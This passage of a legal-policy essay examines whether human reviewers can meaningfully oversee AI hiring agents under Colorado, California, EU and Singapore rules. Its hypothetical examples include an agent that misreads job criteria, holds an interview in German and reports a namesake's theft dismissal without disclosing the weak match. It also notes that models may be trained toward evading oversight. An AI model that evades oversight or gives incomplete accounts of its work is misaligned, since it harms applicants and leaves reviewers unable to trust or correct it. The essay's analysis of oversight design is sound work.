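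The same dependence also makes complete failures more common. In the extreme case, she is alert for either the whole file or none of it, so she catches all three mistakes in 70% of files and none in the other 30%. If the catches were independent, she would miss all three in fewer than 3% of files.

The recruiter's chances of catching a mistake also aren't independent across applicants. The same misreading of the job advertisement affects many files, so she doesn't get a fresh chance to notice it each time. If she believes the job requires German, she will probably approve every refusal based on that requirement.

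### When one mistake produces the next

An agent's early mistake can change the evidence, whereas a wrong score from a scoring tool leaves the applicant's CV as it was. Suppose the agent wrongly decides that the job requires German and holds part of the interview in German. The applicant struggles, and the agent records that she communicated poorly. The recruiter now has two apparent reasons to reject her, and the second is supported by a real transcript. Even if the recruiter notices that German was never required, deleting that requirement from the file won't be enough, because the agent would have to repeat the interview.

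This adds to ordinary automation bias. The radiologists in the mammography experiment could at least look at the same image as the software, but the recruiter mostly reads the agent's own account of what it did. If the agent has merged the records of two people with the same name, it may report a dismissal for theft as fact in its summary, without mentioning that it matched the records by name alone. She would have to open the original profile to find out.

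Approving the plan beforehand may even make her less likely to do this. *Waypoint* describes participants who assumed that an agent had followed its plan and so spent less effort reviewing its code. A recruiter who remembers approving "German an advantage" might likewise not check whether the agent later treated German as a requirement.

Some steps also do harm that a later review can't undo. If the agent asks an applicant's current employer for a reference, her boss learns that she is looking for another job. The recruiter can withdraw a mistaken refusal, but by then the applicant may have accepted a worse offer elsewhere.

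*Securing Computer-Use Agents* recommends that agents prefer reversible actions, such as preparing drafts, where the task allows. The hiring agent could save its 288 refusals as drafts for two days and contact no referees until a person agrees. The delay would inconvenience the employer very little and give the recruiter time to open the original CVs and profiles behind 20 of the refusals. If she doesn't use that time, the same letters will still go out after the two days.

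## What must a human reviewer do for the review to count?

Whether the rules on automated decisions in California's privacy regulations and Britain's data protection law apply depends on a person's involvement. Three other laws set standards for the review itself. Colorado's Act defines "meaningful human review", California's SB 947 requires a person to corroborate some disciplinary decisions and dismissals, and the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to make human oversight possible. These duties start in January 2027 in Colorado, July 2027 in California and December 2027 in the EU.

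| | Colorado's Act | California's SB 947 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| When a person must review | After a refusal, if the applicant asks | Before the employer disciplines or dismisses someone | Depends on the system's risks |
| Who must prove it | Presumably the attorney general | The employer | The provider, but only for the system's design |
| What a regulator could check | Training, files opened, results of reviews | The corroborating evidence and the notice to the employee | Design documents, instructions, training, logs |

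### Colorado: a second look after the refusal

The Colorado General Assembly's definition requires the reviewer to be trained for the task and to have the authority to approve, change or override the decision. She must consider "relevant, available primary evidence" and must not default to the system's output. She also needs enough information to understand the output's intended use and main limitations, the kinds of data used to produce it and the principal factors behind it.

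This standard is demanding, but it applies only when a refused applicant asks for reconsideration. The recruiter who approves 300 outcomes in four seconds would not meet it, because she has considered no evidence and has defaulted to the output. The employer can still keep the four-second approval as long as it properly reviews the cases of people who ask. The Act doesn't require a different person to do that review, so the same recruiter could reconsider her own approval, and she would have some reason to confirm it.

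The Act doesn't define "primary evidence". The term should include the CV and the job advertisement, which are enough to show that German was only an advantage. For the applicant whom the agent confused with a namesake, the recruiter would need the original web page about the dismissal for theft, not the agent's summary of it. If the agent didn't save the page and it has since disappeared, the evidence is no longer "available". The Act's duty to keep records covers only those "reasonably necessary to demonstrate compliance", and an employer could argue that this doesn't include every page an agent opens. An interview transcript is presumably primary evidence too, even if the agent wrongly held half the interview in German, so a reviewer could follow the definition and still repeat the agent's mistake.

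The employer owes a review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", another phrase the Act leaves undefined. An employer would struggle to justify refusing if only ten people asked. If all 288 asked, the reviews would take 144 hours at half an hour each, and the employer would have a stronger case for refusing some of them. The right to a review may therefore become easier to limit as an agent rejects more people. The attorney general could prevent this by treating reviews as an expense that employers must budget for when they use an agent.

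Reviews may also come too late. The employer has 30 days to explain a refusal, and the Act does not require it to keep the vacancy open, so an applicant could win her review after somebody else has started the job.

Inadequate reviews will be hard to detect. The Act doesn't require employers to prove that a review was meaningful, so the attorney general would presumably have to prove that it wasn't. He could ask what training the reviewer had, which files she opened and how often reviews changed the result. But those records may not show whether a reviewer agreed with the system after careful thought or out of habit, and the Act doesn't require employers to test reviewers with planted errors. For the 2026–27 fiscal year, the legislature gave the Department of Law $46,190 to implement the Act, assuming it would need 0.4 of an extra full-time employee.

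### California: corroborating a dismissal

SB 947 doesn't cover hiring, but it would apply if the same employer later used an agent to monitor its staff and the agent proposed dismissing a warehouse worker for repeated lateness. An employer that relies primarily on that output may not use it if the reviewer can't corroborate it or concludes that it is inaccurate, incomplete or misleading.

The review therefore comes before the harm, which is an advantage over Colorado's review. But the final text, which CalMatters reproduces, requires less of the reviewer than an earlier version, which called for "an independent investigation". The reviewer may now use either the data behind the output or other relevant information, such as personnel files, colleagues' reviews or interviews with witnesses, so checking outside the system is optional.

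Suppose the recruiter now handles dismissals too, and the agent has merged a worker's attendance records with those of a colleague who has the same name. If she compares the agent's report with the merged records, they will match, even though a two-minute conversation with the worker's supervisor would show that he is always on time. The worker could argue that checking the same data again doesn't "corroborate" anything, but the statute expressly allows her to use that data.

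SB 947 is strongest on the burden of proof. Once somebody shows that the employer used an automated decision system (ADS), the employer must demonstrate either that it didn't rely primarily on the system or that it met the duties to corroborate and give notice. Through a drafting slip, the clause still refers to a "disciplinary or deactivation decision", although the legislature removed deactivations from the rest of the law. An employer could therefore argue that the burden doesn't shift in dismissals. That argument should fail, because the same sentence ends by referring to "the disciplinary or termination decision".

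The worker must also receive a separate written notice with the decision, stating that the employer relied primarily on an ADS, that a person corroborated the output, and whom he can contact. He can ask for a description of his own data that the system used, but the final text no longer gives him a right to a copy of the data or to the corroborating evidence. He might therefore find out that the agent used "attendance records" without learning that some of them are someone else's.

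The Labor Commissioner can investigate, and a public prosecutor can enforce the law, but the legislature removed a provision that let workers sue. The civil penalty is $500 per violation. An employer might well find paying this cheaper than investigating carefully, although a civil action can also lead to punitive damages.

### The EU: oversight that somebody could carry out

Article 14 of the AI Act mainly concerns design. The provider must build a high-risk system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. Those overseers must be able to understand its capacities and limitations, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system "in a safe state". Under Article 14(4)(b), the provider must also enable them to remain aware of automation bias.

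A provider could probably meet the last duty with a training module and an on-screen warning, but awareness alone doesn't do much. In the Pakistani trial, planted errors misled the doctors even though they had all taken an AI course.

Article 26 requires the deployer, here the employer, to follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Gardhouse and colleagues see a gap because the provider has to specify oversight measures but the deployer doesn't have to carry them out. This seems somewhat overstated. If the instructions tell the employer to have somebody open every CV before a refusal goes out, an employer that skips this step breaches its duty to follow them. The gap is wider when the instructions are vague, and providers have a commercial reason to keep them vague, since an agent that comes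 with 15 hours of compulsory reading per vacancy is harder to sell.

According to *AI Agents Under EU Law*, the provider's risk assessment determines whether the Act requires a person to step in before the system acts, except for biometric identification, where human intervention is compulsory. If automatic refusals would leave an unacceptable risk to applicants' fundamental rights, a person must be able to intervene first. But a provider could decide that a later check is enough because a refusal is reversible, since the employer can send a second email.

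In practice, this may require little of the recruiter. Suppose the provider has given her a stop button, clear explanations and a warning about automation bias, and the employer has given her training and the authority to reject the batch. Both may have complied even if she approves all 300 outcomes in four seconds, unless the instructions required more of her. The employer would still have a problem under Article 22 of the GDPR, where her actual contribution matters.

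A regulator could examine the documents and compare the log of approvals with the instructions. *AI Agents Under EU Law* argues that the provider needs much more, including a record of each proposed action, whom the system notified, what that person decided and why. Without these records, it says, the provider can't show that oversight took place. The records would be excellent evidence, but the argument reads too much into Article 14, which requires that people *can* oversee the system and doesn't make the provider prove that they did.

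### Can a person follow an agent at all?

Gardhouse and colleagues also object, more basically, that Article 14 suits systems whose behaviour a person can follow and interrupt, and that agents often aren't like that. Agents can work much faster than people, and several may work together. An automatic kill switch helps only if somebody foresaw the event that should trigger it. Reversing an agent's work requires a safe earlier state to return to, which may not exist after an irreversible action. The company selling the agent may also know too little about the underlying language model to explain the agent's behaviour.

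The point about kill switches is a weaker objection to the stop button in Article 14, because a person can press it for a reason nobody foresaw. But she has to notice the problem in time, and an agent can send 288 emails before she has finished reading one. If she stopped it after 100, it also isn't clear what would count as a "safe state", since 100 people would have refusals, possibly mistaken ones, and the other 188 would hear nothing.

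The employer could restrict the agent until a person can follow what it does. *AI Agents Under EU Law* recommends enforcing limits outside the language model, in the software that connects it to other systems. If that software lets the hiring agent save drafts but not send them, the agent can't reject an applicant by email, whatever it concludes. An instruction in the prompt would be less reliable, partly because training may have rewarded the model for evading oversight.

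The paper also recommends boundaries that the deployer can adjust, and approval before irreversible actions when the risk is high enough. While one action waits for approval, the agent would carry on with work that doesn't depend on it. The hiring agent could keep reading other CVs while a doubtful identity match waited for the recruiter. Employers would then be less tempted to remove the approval step to save time.

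These measures deal well with irreversible actions. They do less to help a person understand the agent, because much of its influence comes from reading and judging, which need few permissions. It can misread "German an advantage" even if it can access only the advertisement. The employer could go further by setting the criteria itself, banning web searches and making the agent present one applicant at a time. A recruiter could then follow what the agent does, but it would be close to a scoring tool again. Gardhouse and colleagues similarly argue that effective oversight can undermine an agent's main selling point, its ability to work alone.

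The objection shows that some agents can't comply with Article 14, which isn't necessarily a fault in the law. If nobody can effectively oversee an agent that rejects job applicants, the natural reading is that its provider can't lawfully sell it for that purpose. Similarly, a manufacturer can't leave the guard off a saw just because the guard slows the work down. The greater danger is that regulators will accept a stop button and a training certificate as proof that somebody is in control.

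### Relying less on one person's attention

Ben Green proposes that agencies should show that oversight works before they rely on it. None of the three laws requires this. The EU AI Act comes closest, because providers must assess their systems before selling them. But a provider's assessment can't show how one employer's recruiter will behave with 300 files and a deadline.

Experiments with planted errors show that this kind of test is feasible, but not that a legal duty to run one would improve decisions. The employer would also have to repeat the test, because a recruiter's attention can fade, as it seems to have among Anthropic's testers.

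Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), published in January by the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), advises organisations to require human approval at significant checkpoints, such as high-stakes or irreversible actions, and to audit regularly whether that oversight still works. It describes continuous human oversight of everything agents do as "impractical at scale". The digital ministry's launch statement, MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), presents the framework as guidance, so the framework doesn't require an employer to prove anything to a regulator.

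The evidence for checkpoints is indirect. Users of Anthropic's coding agent reject its plans far more often than its permission prompts, which suggests that people look harder at a few large decisions than at many small ones. However, choosing checkpoints by stakes and reversibility could work badly in hiring. The most obvious irreversible step is sending the letters, but a recruiter asked to approve that step would face the same batch of 300 as before. Turning the advertisement into criteria looks minor and is easy to reverse, so an employer might not put a checkpoint there.

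Employers should therefore also place checkpoints where one mistake can affect many later steps. IMDA gives the example of an agent that makes up an inventory figure, which leads other agents to order too much or too little.

IMDA revised the framework in May after feedback from more than 60 companies, and added advice to monitor override rates and response times. Override rates prove little on their own. Response times are more useful, but mainly for detecting bad reviews. A reviewer who gets through 300 applicants in four seconds can't have read the files, but one who takes 15 hours may not have read them either.

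An employer could also have a second recruiter reread a random sample of the refusals. At three minutes each, 30 of the 288 would take 90 minutes. If the misreading about German wrongly eliminated 40 people, the sample has about a 99% chance of including at least one of them. If the agent confused a single applicant with a thief, the chance that the sample includes that applicant's file is only about 10%. Sampling therefore takes little time and is useful for finding repeated mistakes, but it is unreliable for finding isolated ones.

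Those percentages apply only if the sample is random, and the second recruiter still has to recognise the mistake. The number of problems found also depends on who does the audit. In New York, the State Comptroller's staff found far more potential problems than the city's own enforcement department had at the same companies.

Isolated mistakes need a different remedy. The employer could delay each refusal for a few days and send the applicant the main facts the agent relied on, much as the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires for background reports. The recruiter may not notice that a dismissal for theft in the applicant's file is somebody else's, but the applicant will see it immediately. Common sense supports this remedy more than experiments do. It also works only for facts about the applicant herself, since she can't tell whether the agent ranked her fairly against 299 other applicants.

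If employers were liable for the outcome, they could choose their own safeguards but would have to pay if those failed. Colorado's Act applies part of this idea to discrimination. If automated decision-making technology (ADMT) influenced an unlawful decision, a court divides fault between the developer and the employer. Using ADMT doesn't excuse the discrimination, and a contract between the two companies generally can't make one pay for the other's discrimination.

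In the EU, the revised Product Liability Directive makes producers strictly liable for defective software that reaches the market after 9 December 2026. *AI Agents Under EU Law* gives the example of an investor who loses money because an agent used stale data. That example looks wrong, because the directive covers injury, damaged property and destroyed data but not purely financial loss. The directive wouldn't compensate a refused job applicant either.

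There is little evidence yet on whether liability makes companies more careful with agents. Liability can't do much when the people affected don't know what happened or the company can't pay. *AI Agents Under EU Law* reports that traditional insurers are using broad exclusions to avoid covering AI risks. Still, liability can put the cost on the organisations that chose and built the agent. The paper also cites a warning from Fink's legal analysis of Article 14 that a human overseer may become a "liability sponge", taking the blame for failures she couldn't realistically have prevented. The recruiter is in that position if her employer gives her 300 cases and a two-day target.

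### What a reviewer can offer besides catching mistakes

A reviewer who catches few errors can still be worth having. If ten refused applicants ask for a review and the recruiter changes one result, the other nine have at least dealt with someone who listened to them, explained the refusal and could have reversed it. Many people would care about this even if they knew the agent was usually right. It is also hard to see how an employer could take responsibility for a refusal that nobody who works there can explain.

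A hearing also lets an applicant explain something neither the agent nor the recruiter knew, such as that she shares a name with somebody else. Like the call screeners in Allegheny County, a recruiter who has spoken to the applicant should do better than one who has read only the agent's file, although none of the hiring experiments tested this.

If the recruiter also has to write down which documents she opened and why she agreed with the agent, a court can examine her reasons later, which Uber's reviewers made impossible. Some of her reasons will be rationalisations of whatever the agent proposed, but they are still useful because an applicant can challenge a false or irrelevant reason.

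These benefits depend on what the reviewer knows and can do. SB 947 gives a dismissed worker a human contact, but a contact who can only read out the agent's summary isn't much better than the agent. Green's objection also applies, because a polite hearing can make people more willing to accept software that is wrong about hundreds of other people. That risk is a good reason to keep the hearing and also test the software and the reviewers.

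These benefits do not justify nominal review either. If a recruiter approves a decision in four seconds, the applicant has had no chance to speak, nobody at the company knows anything about her case, and the only record is of when the recruiter clicked.
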